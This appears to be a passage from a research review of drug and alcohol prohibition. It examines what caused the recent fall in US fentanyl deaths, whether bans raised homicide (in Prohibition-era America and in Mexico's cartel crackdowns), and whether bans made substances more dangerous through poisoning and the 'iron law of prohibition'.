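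Many things changed in the same direction after the pandemic, so two trends can match by coincidence. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this using inflation, which has no plausible direct effect on overdoses. Its correlation with overdose deaths was 0.63, compared with the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues reported for purity. When Dasgupta and colleagues removed the shared trends, the correlation with inflation became negative. After the same adjustment, falling purity was still associated with falling deaths in the Northeast and Midwest, but not clearly in the South or West.

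The apparent rise and fall in purity may also partly reflect which seizures the DEA tested. In 2023 and 2024 it concentrated on seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy. This weakens both a main piece of evidence for the shock and the regional test, which relies on the same figures. A single national number for purity could miss a real local effect, and each period covered only 12 or 15 months.

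Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, measured supply differently, by fentanyl's share of drug seizures. That share fell only from 28.8 to 23.2 percent while opioid deaths halved. Comparing states over time, they associated the change with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2 percent of the decline. But they did not account for the strength of the seized drugs, so their measure would not change if dealers sold the same number of bags with half as much fentanyl in each.

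Midgette and Reuter conclude that two other proposed causes, wider access to naloxone and to buprenorphine, were too small to explain the halving of deaths. Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became available without a prescription in March 2023, but an early study found that only about 9 percent of pharmacies stocked it. Canada had made naloxone available seven years earlier, yet its deaths fell at about the same time as America's. The US government also let more doctors prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients barely changed.

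Some researchers think changes in what dealers sold may have mattered more to the decline in deaths. Xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that can cause severe wounds, was in about 20 percent of fentanyl powder in early 2022 and almost 40 percent two years later. In one study of people in two Midwestern cities, 46 of 52 said they had responded to xylazine by using less, changing how they took drugs or stopping. Both xylazine and the decline in deaths spread from east to west.

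The number of people at risk may also have shrunk. Fentanyl-related overdoses killed 403,000 people between 2015 and 2023, and fewer young people seem to be starting to use. Singer (2026), in *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations*, describes how the epidemiologists Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal argue that the pandemic pushed deaths above their long-term trend and killed many of the most vulnerable users early. If so, deaths would have fallen afterwards even if supply had not changed.

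However, a general recovery from the pandemic doesn't easily explain why the decline was so concentrated in fentanyl deaths. Midgette and Reuter report that overdose deaths not involving fentanyl have stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. Something specific to fentanyl must have changed, whether in its supply or in how people used it. A supply shock probably accelerated the decline from late 2023, but it cannot explain why deaths in some states started falling earlier.

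### How long the fentanyl decline may last

Vangelov and colleagues warn that "we should not assume that the reductions will continue much longer". Traffickers could buy precursors from India or elsewhere, make fentanyl from different chemicals, or switch to other drugs. Canadian dealers have already replaced some fentanyl with close chemical relatives, and nitazenes, a separate family of potent synthetic opioids, are appearing more often in American toxicology reports.

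The decline has nevertheless outlasted most earlier precursor shocks. Overdose deaths from all drugs fell by another 12 percent in the year to March 2026, although they rose in 430 counties (Jennings 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*). The supply-shock researchers cannot fully explain why traffickers have not adapted sooner. The shortage may have ended, with deaths staying low because users changed their habits or found treatment. Reuter and his colleagues suspect that a recent slowdown in the decline means producers have found other sources.

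### What made some shocks last

The number of suppliers matters, but it doesn't explain the differences in duration by itself:

| Shock | Concentration of supply | Who cut it | Alternatives | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US methamphetamine, 1995 | Two firms sold over half the precursors | US government | Probably other precursor suppliers | Price: 4 months; use: up to 18 months |
| Australian heroin, 2001 | A major import route | Police, at least in part | Cocaine and methamphetamine | Deaths below peak for over a decade |
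| Afghan opium, 2022 | One country grew about 80% | The Taliban | Old stocks, Myanmar heroin, synthetic opioids | Three very small harvests, then a partial recovery |
| North American fentanyl, 2023 | Chinese firms sold most precursors | Possibly China | Other precursors and opioids | US deaths still falling in early 2026 |

In 1995 the two American firms held a large share of the market, but other firms could sell the same chemicals. The Taliban controlled the land where most of the world's opium grew, and a new growing region takes time to develop. They could also enforce the ban across the country, whereas foreign-funded eradication had depended on a weak government. China has similar power over its chemical firms. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* notes that few countries have the regulatory capacity to control precursors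 on a large scale.

That cooperation can end when a government's interests change. China's help on fentanyl has often collapsed during wider disputes with the United States, and Afghan farmers have returned to poppies as poverty deepened. Precursor control works best when few firms make the input, their governments want to stop the trade, and the input has no substitute. Supporters of AI chip controls argue that chips meet the same conditions.

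Researchers study the attempts to cut supply that visibly disrupted a market, so these four shocks are not a fair sample of all attempts. The American price of cocaine spiked several times between 1981 and 2007, but Caulkins and Reuter found that no spike lasted more than a few quarters. A government that copies the Australian or Afghan crackdown should therefore expect a smaller effect than those cases suggest.

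## Did the bans create violence and organised crime?

Both alcohol and drug prohibition led sellers to kill one another, but it is less clear that the bans raised the total number of killings. The best studies of American alcohol bans find little or no lasting rise in murder, probably because people who drank less got into fewer deadly fights. In Mexico, by contrast, crackdowns on drug traffickers after 2006 caused a large and lasting rise in killings.

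### Why black markets can turn violent

People in legal markets can take disputes over money to court, and Americans filed 13.6 million civil cases in state courts in 2006 (Owens, 2009, *Are underground markets really more violent?*). An illegal dealer whose customer won't pay cannot sue, so he must accept the loss or use force. Miron, in *Drug Prohibition and Violence*, adds that rival dealers cannot compete by advertising, so they may fight over territory instead. Dealers also avoid going to the police even when someone robs them of legal property. And they have less reason than a legal firm to avoid violence, because they are already hiding from the police.

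When demand is inelastic, a ban that raises the price also raises sellers' revenue, which makes these fights worse. In *Violence in Illicit Markets*, a study funded under a contract with the tobacco company Altria, Prieger and Kulick (2014) point out that enforcement against buyers can lower revenue even when demand is inelastic, because it reduces demand.

Arrests can start fights between sellers who had managed to avoid them. Two gangs that have divided a city between them may live in peace for years, until the police arrest one gang's leader and the other gang tries to take his territory. Frequent arrests also stop buyers and sellers from building the trust that lets them do business without threats.

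Illegal profits also pay for bribes. Miron argues that corrupt police and judges make the legal system even less useful for settling disputes, so people settle more of them by force.

Researchers often divide drug violence into three types, following the criminologist Paul Goldstein. *Systemic* violence comes from the trade itself, such as fights over debts and territory. *Economic-compulsive* violence comes from users who rob people to pay for drugs, and *psychopharmacological* violence comes from intoxication. A ban should increase systemic violence and reduce psychopharmacological violence. If it raises prices, it may also increase economic-compulsive violence.

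Goldstein and colleagues classified homicides committed in a sample of New York police precincts in 1988, during the crack epidemic. About 39 percent were systemic, meaning they arose from the drug trade, and only 7.5 percent came from the effects of drugs or alcohol on behaviour. The classification relied on police reports, and it describes one city at a very violent time.

### Why the national homicide figures mislead

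The official American homicide rate seems to link Prohibition to a rise in murder, but the rate was already climbing before the national ban. It rose from 4.6 per 100,000 people in 1910 to 6.8 in 1920 and 9.7 in 1933, the year of repeal, then fell to 5.0 by 1944, according to figures reproduced by the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy. Thornton's Cato Institute paper gives a similar series for large cities, with 5.6 in the first decade of the century, 8.4 in the second and 10 in the 1920s. Nearly two-thirds of the rise in these cities came before national Prohibition, although Thornton attributes part of that earlier increase to state alcohol bans and the first federal drug law.

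Much of the recorded rise in the national murder rate reflects changes in which states were counted. In 1900 only ten states belonged to the Census Bureau's system for registering deaths. More joined almost every year until the system covered the whole country in 1933, and the states that joined just before Prohibition had especially high murder rates. If ten states with 4 murders per 100,000 people are in the system, and ten equally large states with 10 murders per 100,000 join, the recorded rate jumps from 4 to 7 with no increase in murders. In 1995 Douglas Eckberg estimated what the national rate would have been with complete records and found no dramatic rise.

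The country was also becoming more urban, and cities had more murders. Owens found that when the urban share of a state's population rose by three percentage points, its murder rate rose by about 16.5 percent. And in many states, state bans had already ended legal sales before 1920.

The best-known evidence that bans increase murder is Miron (1999), *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, which compared the national homicide rate over most of the twentieth century with the enforcement of alcohol and drug prohibition. Murder was more common when enforcement was heavier, even after Miron controlled for the age of the population, imprisonment, the economy, guns and the death penalty. He concluded that the two bans had substantially raised the homicide rate. A later study by Miron and two colleagues, with data up to 2005, reached a similar result.

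Owens points out that Miron's 1999 study used the uncorrected homicide figures. The study also follows a single country with only two long periods of heavy enforcement, so anything else that changed in those periods could explain the link it found. But Jensen's *Prohibition, Alcohol, and Murder* (2000) used Eckberg's corrected rates and still found that Prohibition and its enforcement increased homicide. According to a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts, the same analysis also found that drinking increased homicide and that prohibition laws reduced drinking.

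### States that banned alcohol at different times

As with drinking, the state laws offer a better test. Owens (2011), in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?*, used them to compare murder rates within each state before and after it banned alcohol sales. In the 2009 draft of the study, the apparent effect shrinks as Owens allows for more of the other differences between places and years:

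| What the comparison allows for | Murder rate under a ban, compared with legal sales |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% higher |
| Lasting differences between states | About 20% higher |
| Those differences and urban growth | 8% higher |
| Also education, immigration and other population changes | 6% higher, but not clearly different from zero |
| Also changes that affected the whole country in a given year | Less than 1% higher |

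Owens concludes in the published study that murder rates did not rise on average when states outlawed the alcohol trade. The last row of the table, like the state comparison of cirrhosis deaths, covers only the state laws. Murder rates were about a third higher after the ban in states that also stopped people importing liquor for themselves, a restriction that left more business for criminals. But that link disappeared when Owens allowed for nationwide trends.

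Gang killings could have risen and drunken killings fallen without changing the total. The old death records did not list motives, so Owens (2014) used victims' ages instead. In FBI records since 1974, victims of black-market violence are 60 percent more likely than other homicide victims to be in their twenties. People killed in arguments or by relatives are more often under 20 or over 30.

Owens then looked for the same pattern in deaths from 1900 to 1940. Her summary of the study, *Evidence from Prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market*, reports that under the alcohol bans the homicide rate for people in their twenties rose by as much as 18 percent relative to other ages. The shift was largest in northern, urban states with many immigrants, where popular histories place the bootlegging gangs. This suggests that killings connected to the illegal alcohol trade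 rose while killings connected to drunkenness fell. That inference assumes that the age pattern of the 1970s and later also applied in the 1920s, and it cannot show how many people bootleggers killed.

### Cities that did not choose to go dry

States may have banned alcohol because crime was already rising, which would make the bans look more harmful than they were. *Murder and the black market* (Livingston, 2016) reduces this problem by studying large cities, which mostly opposed prohibition and had it forced on them by state or national law. Of the 64 cities in the data, only Cambridge and Fall River in Massachusetts had voted to go dry in the 1910s. Livingston found that homicides fell as soon as states began enforcing a ban, but that after three years the ban no longer had a measurable effect.

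Criminals need time to set up a black market, which may explain why the early fall did not last. In an earlier draft of the study, Livingston tried to separate the amount of drinking from the danger of the trade, using arrests for drunkenness as a proxy for the size of the alcohol market. An extra 1,000 arrests per 100,000 residents was associated with about 1.1 more murders per 100,000 when alcohol was legal and about 1.7 more under a ban.

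By that estimate, a ban reduced murder only if it cut arrests for drunkenness by more than a third. In Boston, arrests fell by 41 percent between 1914 and 1925, and the murder rate fell from 3.8 to 3.3 per 100,000. In Chicago, arrests rose by 37 percent and the murder rate rose from 10 to 15.1. But if the police became more tolerant of drunks during Prohibition, murders per arrest would rise even without more violence in the alcohol trade.

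A legal source of alcohol does not always prevent violence. In 1893 South Carolina banned private sales and opened its own shops, which offered less variety at monopoly prices. *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails* (Bodenhorn 2016) found that homicide rose by about 30 to 60 percent in the counties that enforced the law more vigorously.

None of these studies measures organised crime directly, but the illegal trade was large. According to Owens, Canadian customs recorded 665,000 gallons of whiskey leaving for the United States in 1925 and 1.2 million in 1928. The claim that Prohibition built up the American mafia rests more on the histories of particular gangs than on statistics.

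### Mexico's crackdown on traffickers

Mexico's drug gangs are much better documented. Dell reports in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) that the country had six major trafficking organisations at the end of 2006, and that by early 2008 one of these or a local drug gang was operating in 68 percent of its municipalities. The gangs earned between $14 billion and $48 billion a year from the American market, while Mexico's own drug market was worth about $560 million. They also extorted money from small businesses that had nothing to do with drugs.

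President Felipe Calderón, of the National Action Party (PAN), began a campaign against the traffickers in December 2006. Mexico had 8,686 homicides in 2007 and 25,329 in 2010, and drug-related killings made up three-quarters of the increase. The timing alone does not prove that the campaign caused the increase, because governments tend to send police where they already expect trouble.

Dell therefore looked at close elections for mayor between 2007 and 2010. PAN mayors were more likely to support the crackdown, but luck largely decides the winner of a very close race. Towns where the PAN barely won should otherwise resemble towns where it barely lost, and Dell found that they had had similar levels of violence before the elections.

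After close elections, towns the PAN won had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 residents a year than towns it lost. Drug violence rose to 5.5 times its previous level where the party won and doubled where it lost. More than 85 percent of the drug-related violence was traffickers killing each other, and the increase was concentrated in the towns most valuable to them. Dell concludes that crackdowns weakened the group in control and encouraged its rivals to attack.

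The crackdowns also moved the trade to other towns. Dell built a model in which traffickers take the cheapest roads to the American border and avoid towns with a narrowly elected PAN mayor. When the model predicted that a route would shift into a new municipality, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 percent, which suggests that traffickers had changed their routes. The chance of at least one drug-related killing there in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent. A study that looked only at the towns where the crackdowns took place would miss those extra deaths.

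Better coordination between towns might limit this problem. Depetris and Gutierrez (2025) also use close Mexican elections, and find that a municipality works more with its neighbours on law enforcement when the party governing them narrowly wins there too. The effect was strongest when violence was widespread. Dell cites earlier research in which Durante and Gutierrez argue that such coordination can reduce drug violence.

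### When cocaine becomes scarce

Enforcement in one country can also increase violence in another. In *Scarcity without Leviathan*, Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020) studied what happened in Mexico when Colombian authorities seized more cocaine. They compared individual months from December 2006 to December 2010, because both governments changed their drug policies at the end of 2006 and comparing whole years would have mixed up the effects of the two changes.

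Mexican homicides rose in the months when Colombia seized more cocaine. According to the Cato Institute's summary of a study by Castillo and colleagues, a 1 percent increase in seizures raised the Mexican homicide rate by 0.06 to 0.09 percent, so doubling seizures would raise it by roughly 4 to 6 percent. The effect was about twice as large near the American border. Castillo and colleagues estimate that the decline in Colombian supply explains 10 to 14 percent of the rise in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2009.

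"Scarcity without Leviathan" argues that scarcity raised the price of cocaine enough to increase the revenue Mexican cartels fought over. The monthly pattern fits this, but the yearly figures are less convincing. Colombia's net supply fell by about 62 percent between 2006 and 2009, while the American street price rose by only 37 percent. If sales had fallen as much as supply did, revenue would have dropped by almost half. For revenue to have risen, sales must have fallen much less, which is possible because the cartels also bought some cocaine from Peru and Bolivia.

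In Colombia, more coca production led to more violence. *Rural Windfall or a New Resource Curse?* (Angrist and Kugler, 2008) studied the years after much of the production of coca paste, an early stage of cocaine, moved there from Peru and Bolivia. Rural areas where coca production grew became considerably more violent, while violence in cities changed little. An earlier version of the study found that violence grew faster in provinces where guerrillas had been present before the coca arrived. Residents gained little from the boom, mostly extra income from self-employment and more work for teenage boys.

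Violence followed a shortage in Mexico and a boom in Colombia. The common factor was probably that armed groups could get more money. The Colombian case is weaker evidence about prohibition itself, because the country was already in a civil war and armed groups can also fight over legal goods such as diamonds and gold.

### Illegal markets that stay peaceful

A ban alone is not enough to cause violence, since many black markets are not violent. Miron, who favours legalising drugs, gives several examples. Homicide rates were far lower under the early state bans on alcohol and the federal drug bans of the 1940s and 1950s than in recent decades. Western European countries ban much the same drugs as the United States but have far lower murder rates. Around 2001 the American rate was 7.1 per 100,000, compared with 0.4 in Britain and an average of 1.6 across the richer countries in the OECD. Those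 figures cover all homicides, so drug policy can explain only part of the gap.

Miron thinks the main difference is how hard governments enforce their bans. Under a loosely enforced law, many people get what they want through exemptions, and the courts still protect those transactions. For several decades Britain let doctors prescribe heroin quite freely to people dependent on it. American doctors could also supply opiate users for several years after the 1914 drug law. When governments closed these routes, more of the trade moved to criminals.

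But enforcement does not explain everything. The number of Americans locked up for drug offences kept rising in the 1990s, while violence fell. Miron describes a rival explanation by Roland Fryer and colleagues, who argue that crack dealers fought in the 1980s because they had not yet settled who controlled which street corner, and that the killing declined once they had. Miron replies that dealers have plenty of other things to fight about, but the theory explains the timing of the 1990s decline better than enforcement does.

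Evidence from Mexico also suggests that violence depends on how stable criminal control is. Cocaine shortages increased violence only in municipalities where at least two cartels were competing. The effect was larger in areas that had traditionally supported the PAN, where the authorities removed cartel leaders more often. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) explains this with a model in which traffickers either share the profits or fight for all of them. A boss has a reason to keep the peace only if he expects to stay in business for years, rather than be dead or in prison soon. Low violence can therefore be a sign that one criminal group has taken complete control of the market.

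The risk of punishment for murder also differs widely. Fewer than 20 percent of Mexican homicides lead to an arrest, and in several of the most violent states the police solve only 3 to 7 percent. Castillo and Kronick argue that a government can reduce violence without increasing the drug supply only if it concentrates on the most violent traffickers. Dell likewise recommends putting more effort into enforcing homicide laws.

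### Market killings and drunken killings

Banning alcohol has a better chance of preventing violence than banning any other drug. About 40 percent of Americans under criminal justice supervision, including prison and probation, say they had been drinking when they committed their offence. Owens notes that alcohol is the only mood-altering substance shown to make people more violent in laboratory experiments. The fall in injury deaths during South Africa's 2020 alcohol ban is consistent with a ban preventing violence.

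Whether American Prohibition raised or lowered murder depends on how much people would have drunk without it, the same disputed baseline used to estimate its effect on drinking. On Livingston's draft figures, a ban had to cut arrests for drunkenness by more than one-third to reduce murder. Arrests fell by more than that, but Dills and colleagues attributed only part of the fall to Prohibition. If the ban itself cut arrests by 25 percent, Livingston's figures imply that murders linked to alcohol would have been about 12 percent higher than without it.

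Bans on heroin and cocaine probably prevent less violence, because the evidence that these drugs make users violent is much weaker. The New York figures support this, with about five systemic killings for each one caused by intoxication. That ratio would change if the drugs were legal, since more people might use them. The only recent American test is cannabis. Miron reports that violent crime in cities stayed level or fell slightly after their states legalised or decriminalised it.

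## Did the bans make drink and drugs more dangerous?

Prohibition made drinking more dangerous. Poisoned liquor probably killed more than a thousand Americans in most years of the ban, and drinkers moved from beer to spirits. Buyers of illegal drugs also cannot check what is in them, and some die as a result. Researchers disagree much more about the *iron law of prohibition*, the claim that stricter enforcement makes banned products more potent.

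Contamination and potency are separate dangers. Gin of ordinary strength can blind a drinker if it contains wood alcohol. An uncontaminated spirit of 85 percent alcohol has twice as much alcohol per glass as whiskey.

### Poison in industrial alcohol

Factories use ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, as a solvent and raw material. In the early 1900s the federal government exempted industrial alcohol from the tax on spirits if producers *denatured* it with poisons such as benzine, formaldehyde, gasoline or methanol. Methanol, also called wood alcohol, can blind or kill people who drink it.

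During Prohibition this tax rule became a danger to drinkers. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) reports that as old stocks of liquor ran out, bootleggers began redistilling industrial alcohol to make it drinkable. The government responded in the mid-1920s by requiring industrial alcohol to contain very high levels of methanol, which redistilling can hardly remove.

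Estimates of the deaths vary widely. The chief medical examiner of New York City, Charles Norris, put the national toll from "poison liquor" at 11,700 in 1927. In support, he cited tests in which the Philadelphia police found poisons in 95 percent of thousands of samples, but many people must have survived drinking liquor with traces of poison. A history quoted in Thornton's Cato Institute paper gives 4,154 deaths in 1925, up from 1,064 in 1920. Another writer estimates that the poisons the government required killed at least 1,600 people a year.

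The denaturing rule therefore caused some of these deaths, and a government could have banned alcohol without that rule. But bootleggers also sold methanol itself and badly made spirits, so the ban would have led to some poisonings anyway.

The largest single poisoning of the period came from Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine that was about 70 to 80 percent alcohol. Pharmacies could sell it as long as it contained enough bitter ginger to put drinkers off. Inspectors tested it by boiling off the liquid and weighing the solids left behind. In 1930 two Boston manufacturers replaced much of the ginger with an industrial chemical, tri-ortho-cresyl phosphate, which passed the test and did not spoil the taste. The chemical damaged the nerves of tens of thousands of people, and many never fully recovered the use of their legs.

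### Accidental deaths after repeal

As in their study of infant deaths, Jacks and colleagues used the uneven timing of repeal to test whether legal liquor reduced poisonings. They collected death records from 963 cities for 1933–36 and compared cities that had legalised sales with those still dry, allowing for lasting differences between cities, nationwide changes and separate trends in each state. Their main estimates leave out the 17 largest cities, nearly all of which went wet at once and may never have been dry in practice.

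In the May 2023 revision of their study, Jacks and colleagues found that deaths from accidents not involving cars fell by 11.6 percent in the years after a city legalised alcohol. The study appeared in *Explorations in Economic History* that same year. The first version, from December 2020, put the fall at 10.1 percent and also reported a 14.7 percent fall in homicides, which is no longer in the revision's main estimates.

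These cities had about 33,000 such deaths a year. A fall of 11.6 percent would have prevented 3,825 of them if every city had legalised alcohol in December 1933. Jacks and colleagues estimate that repeal prevented 3,277 deaths a year, after allowing for when cities actually legalised it.

They attribute the fall to fewer poisonings, but the death records group poisonings with falls, drownings, lightning strikes and attacks by venomous animals. Legal alcohol should have caused more drunken falls and drownings, so poisonings may have dropped by more than the total. More detailed records from Ohio show a 30 percent drop in one category of poisoning between 1931–33 and 1934–36. However, alcohol became legal throughout the state in 1934, and deaths from all causes fell there by 16.7 percent, so repeal may explain only part of the drop in poisonings.

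Deaths from diseases unrelated to alcohol did not change, so a general improvement in health is a less likely explanation. In a longer comparison of 360 larger cities, however, the fall in accidental deaths was no longer statistically clear by the fourth year. Deaths in car accidents also fell, which is hard to explain if people could buy alcohol more easily.

Jacks and colleagues conclude that repeal was probably bad for public health overall, because they had earlier linked it to 4,493 additional infant deaths a year, about 1,200 more than the accidental deaths it prevented. But the infant figure covers the whole country, while the accident figure covers only cities with more than 10,000 people, which held about half the population. If repeal also prevented more than 1,200 poisoning deaths a year in small towns and the countryside, the deaths it prevented would outnumber the additional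 infant deaths.

### Drugs with unknown contents

The contents of illegal drugs are unpredictable even though no law requires anyone to poison them. The chemist Edward Sisco tests traces from used syringes and empty bags collected at needle exchanges in five American states. His laboratory found 174 combinations of substances in 496 samples from 2021 and 2022, according to Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023). Some contained the animal tranquilliser xylazine. Sisco warns that if legislators ban xylazine too, suppliers may replace it with another sedative.

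Dealers often don't know what they are selling either. Pardo and Reuter (2020) explain in *Enforcement strategies for fentanyl and other synthetic opioids* that suppliers mix fentanyl into heroin or press it into pills that look like genuine medicines. Illegal manufacturers don't test whether they have spread the drug evenly through a batch. A dose of fentanyl weighs only a milligram or two, so a small mixing error can double it.

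Police seizures may make this problem worse. A study of Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis, found that fatal overdoses rose near places where police had seized opioids, and the increase lasted three weeks. The researchers think users had lost a dealer whose product they knew and had to buy from strangers. Jennifer Carroll, one of the researchers, told Undark that the deaths come less from potency than from people being unable to judge their dose.

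However, a drug can be dangerous even when its dose is known. *New Drugs, Old Misery* (Caulkins and Humphreys, 2023) points out that prescription opioids are among the most heavily regulated consumer goods, yet they led hundreds of thousands of Americans to addiction, death or both. Legal supply removes most contamination, but it can also expose more people to the drug.

### Why smugglers prefer strong products

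Richard Cowan, who later ran an organisation campaigning to legalise marijuana, named the iron law in a 1986 essay on crack cocaine. He wrote that drugs grow stronger as the police crack down harder on them. In his Cato Institute paper, Thornton gives a broader version, predicting that banned products will become stronger, vary more in strength and contain more unknown or dangerous substances.

The economic argument for the law is the *Alchian–Allen effect*, named after Armen Alchian and William Allen. It applies when the same fixed cost is added to cheap and expensive versions of a good. Henderson's *The Economics of Prohibition*, a review of Thornton's book of the same name, explains it by comparing a ban to an equal tax on every unit of beer and whiskey.

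Suppose beer is 5 percent alcohol and sells for $1 a gallon, while whiskey is 50 percent alcohol and sells for $10. A gallon of either takes up the same space in a smuggler's truck, so a ban adds $5 to both:

| | Beer | Whiskey |
|---|---|---|
| Legal price per gallon | $1 | $10 |
| Price per gallon under the ban | $6 | $15 |
| Increase | 500% | 50% |
| Legal price per gallon of pure alcohol | $20 | $20 |
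| Price per gallon of pure alcohol under the ban | $120 | $30 |

Both drinks have become more expensive, but whiskey now costs only 2.5 times as much as beer instead of ten times. Before the ban, a drinker who cared only about the alcohol could have bought either. Now beer is four times as expensive a way to get it. If B and W are the legal prices of beer and whiskey, and *t* is the added cost per gallon, the relative price of whiskey is:

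(W + t) ÷ (B + t)

This ratio falls towards 1 as *t* rises. If stricter enforcement raised the smuggling cost from $5 to $20 a gallon, whiskey would cost only about 1.4 times as much as beer. This is the reasoning behind Cowan's claim that potency rises with enforcement.

A ban shifts people to stronger drink only if bulk is a large part of what makes smuggling expensive. If judges instead punished sellers according to the amount of pure alcohol, the ban might raise the price of a gallon of beer from $1 to $6 and a gallon of whiskey from $10 to $60. Whiskey would still cost ten times as much as beer.

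The effect also occurs without a ban. Nesbit (2018) explains that a tax of a fixed amount per unit on a legal good makes people buy less of it and leads some to choose a higher-quality version. Thornton illustrates the effect with American football fans, who usually drink beer but smuggle brandy, bourbon and rum into stadiums that ban alcohol.

### From beer to spirits

Alcohol prices during Prohibition changed as the theory predicts. In Fisher's quotations, beer prices rose by more than 700 percent and spirits prices by 270 percent, so beer became more than twice as expensive relative to spirits. General inflation does not affect this comparison, because it raises both prices.

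These figures deserve some caution because Fisher collected them to show that Prohibition was working, and modern readers know them mainly through Thornton's paper for Cato, a libertarian think tank whose writers oppose drug prohibition. But Fisher and Thornton drew opposite conclusions from the same prices, which makes it less likely that either invented the pattern.

A Cato Institute article on fentanyl also reports that spirits and fortified wine rose from 40 percent of alcohol consumption before Prohibition to almost 90 percent. That figure probably measures spending. Henderson objected that Thornton's book gave only what people spent on each drink during the ban, when the argument depends on how much they drank. If beer becomes more expensive and people drink less of it, spending on beer can rise or fall.

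Warburton's estimates of quantities, given in a note in Thornton's Cato paper, weaken this objection. He estimated that Americans drank about one-third as much beer per person in 1929 as in 1909, but more wine and more spirits. The shift towards stronger drinks was therefore real. Warburton thought he might have underestimated sales of spirits.

The 90 percent figure is harder to accept. Before Prohibition, Americans spent about as much on beer as on spirits. If they spent $100 on each, then one-third as much beer at eight times the price would cost about $267, and as much spirits as before at 3.7 times the price would cost $370. Spirits would then make up 58 percent of spending on the two. To reach 90 percent, people would have had to drink about six and a half times as much spirits as before. Homemade beer may explain part of the gap, because people drank it without paying a seller.

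Warburton's figures also count against Cowan's claim about enforcement. Federal spending on enforcement at least doubled during the 1920s, so by that claim the share of spirits should have kept growing. But most of the shift to spirits came when the ban began, and the balance between beer and spirits barely changed after that. Between 1921 and 1929, consumption per person rose by 463 percent for beer and 520 percent for spirits.

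Individual drinks seem to have become stronger too. Thornton writes that most estimates put the potency of Prohibition-era products at no less than 150 percent of the normal level, or one and a half times as strong. Undark reports this as a 150 percent increase, which would make them two and a half times as strong. The examples behind the claim, such as beer with 19 percent alcohol, are extreme and come from a popular history. Ordinary brewing cannot produce beer that strong, so someone had presumably added spirits.

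Fisher claimed that it took only a tenth as much bootleg liquor as legal liquor to make someone drunk. This helped his case, because he was trying to explain why so many people were still being arrested for drunkenness if, as he believed, Americans were drinking much less. Thornton nevertheless treats the claim as an admission by an opponent.

After repeal, people quickly went back to beer and wine, according to the Cato article. This fits the theory, since legal brewers no longer had to hide their barrels. Beer also had a head start, because Congress allowed weak beer and wine several months before spirits. Americans still drank much less alcohol in total in the 1930s than before the ban.

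### Did prohibition replace heroin with fentanyl?

In 2017 the public health researchers Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis used the iron law to explain the American opioid crisis. The authorities first made prescription painkillers harder to get and misuse, and many users turned to heroin. Heroin deaths rose by 45 percent between 2010 and 2011 alone. Efforts to stop heroin then favoured fentanyl, which is more compact. Other researchers have adopted the argument. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* calls fentanyl's replacement of heroin in British Columbia a prime example of the iron law.

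Fentanyl is easier to smuggle than heroin. Pardo and Reuter estimate that it is about 30 times as potent, so an envelope with 5 grams of fentanyl replaces one with 150 grams of heroin. One researcher calculated that all the illegal fentanyl that entered the United States in 2016 would have fitted into about ten industrial barrels.

But fentanyl's low cost gave traffickers another reason to switch. Caulkins and Humphreys report that at the higher levels of the trade, it costs as little as a hundredth as much per dose as heroin. It needs no farmland, harvest or farm workers, and chemists can make it year-round. Pardo and Reuter report that a kilogram of nearly pure fentanyl cost about $5,000 online, while a kilogram of heroin cost $50,000 in the United States. Because that kilogram of fentanyl replaced 30 kilograms of heroin, it cost about 1/300 as much for the same effect.

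The effects of production costs and prohibition are hard to separate in that comparison. The $50,000 is the price of heroin after smugglers have brought it into the country, so much of it compensates them for risk. Legal heroin would cost less, and fentanyl's advantage would be smaller. But a producer who faced no police would still save money by making an opioid in a laboratory.

Methamphetamine is a better test, because a dose is about the same size as a dose of cocaine and so no easier to hide. Yet it has taken a larger share of the American stimulant market. In Los Angeles an ounce costs $100 to $200, compared with almost $1,000 for cocaine. Midgette and Reuter (2024) suggest that cheap methamphetamine may have reduced cocaine use, which fell even though the Andes were producing much more of the drug. A synthetic drug can evidently displace a plant-based one just by being cheaper.

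### Evidence against the iron law

The timing of fentanyl's rise also fits the iron law badly. Chemists first made the drug in 1959, and its cost advantage over heroin was clear by the 1970s. But it took over only after about 2014, when American imprisonment for drug offences had been declining for several years, rather than in the 1980s or 1990s, when imprisonment was rising steeply.

In some cases enforcement kept fentanyl off the market. Between 2005 and 2007 a laboratory in Mexico made fentanyl that dealers in the Midwest sold as heroin, and more than 1,000 people died. The outbreak ended after the authorities found the laboratory. Caulkins and Humphreys think such enforcement spared a generation of Americans from illegal fentanyl. Pardo and Reuter add that some early producers lacked a network for distributing the drug, so enforcement may not be the only reason it stayed off the market.

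Caulkins also told Undark that traffickers don't behave as if bulk mattered much. Many of the fentanyl pills that reach the United States weigh 120 milligrams and contain about 2 milligrams of the drug, which makes them less than 2 percent pure. If traffickers needed to save space, they could ship pure powder and press the pills after crossing the border. On Pardo and Reuter's figures, 2 milligrams of fentanyl has the effect of about 60 milligrams of heroin, so the pill weighs about twice as much as the pure heroin it replaces.

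Harder enforcement can even make drugs weaker. Purity fell during the methamphetamine shortage of 1995 and the Australian heroin shortage. Some banned drugs nearly disappear. The sedative methaqualone, sold as Quaaludes, almost vanished from the United States in the 1980s after the government banned its production and other countries controlled its precursors.

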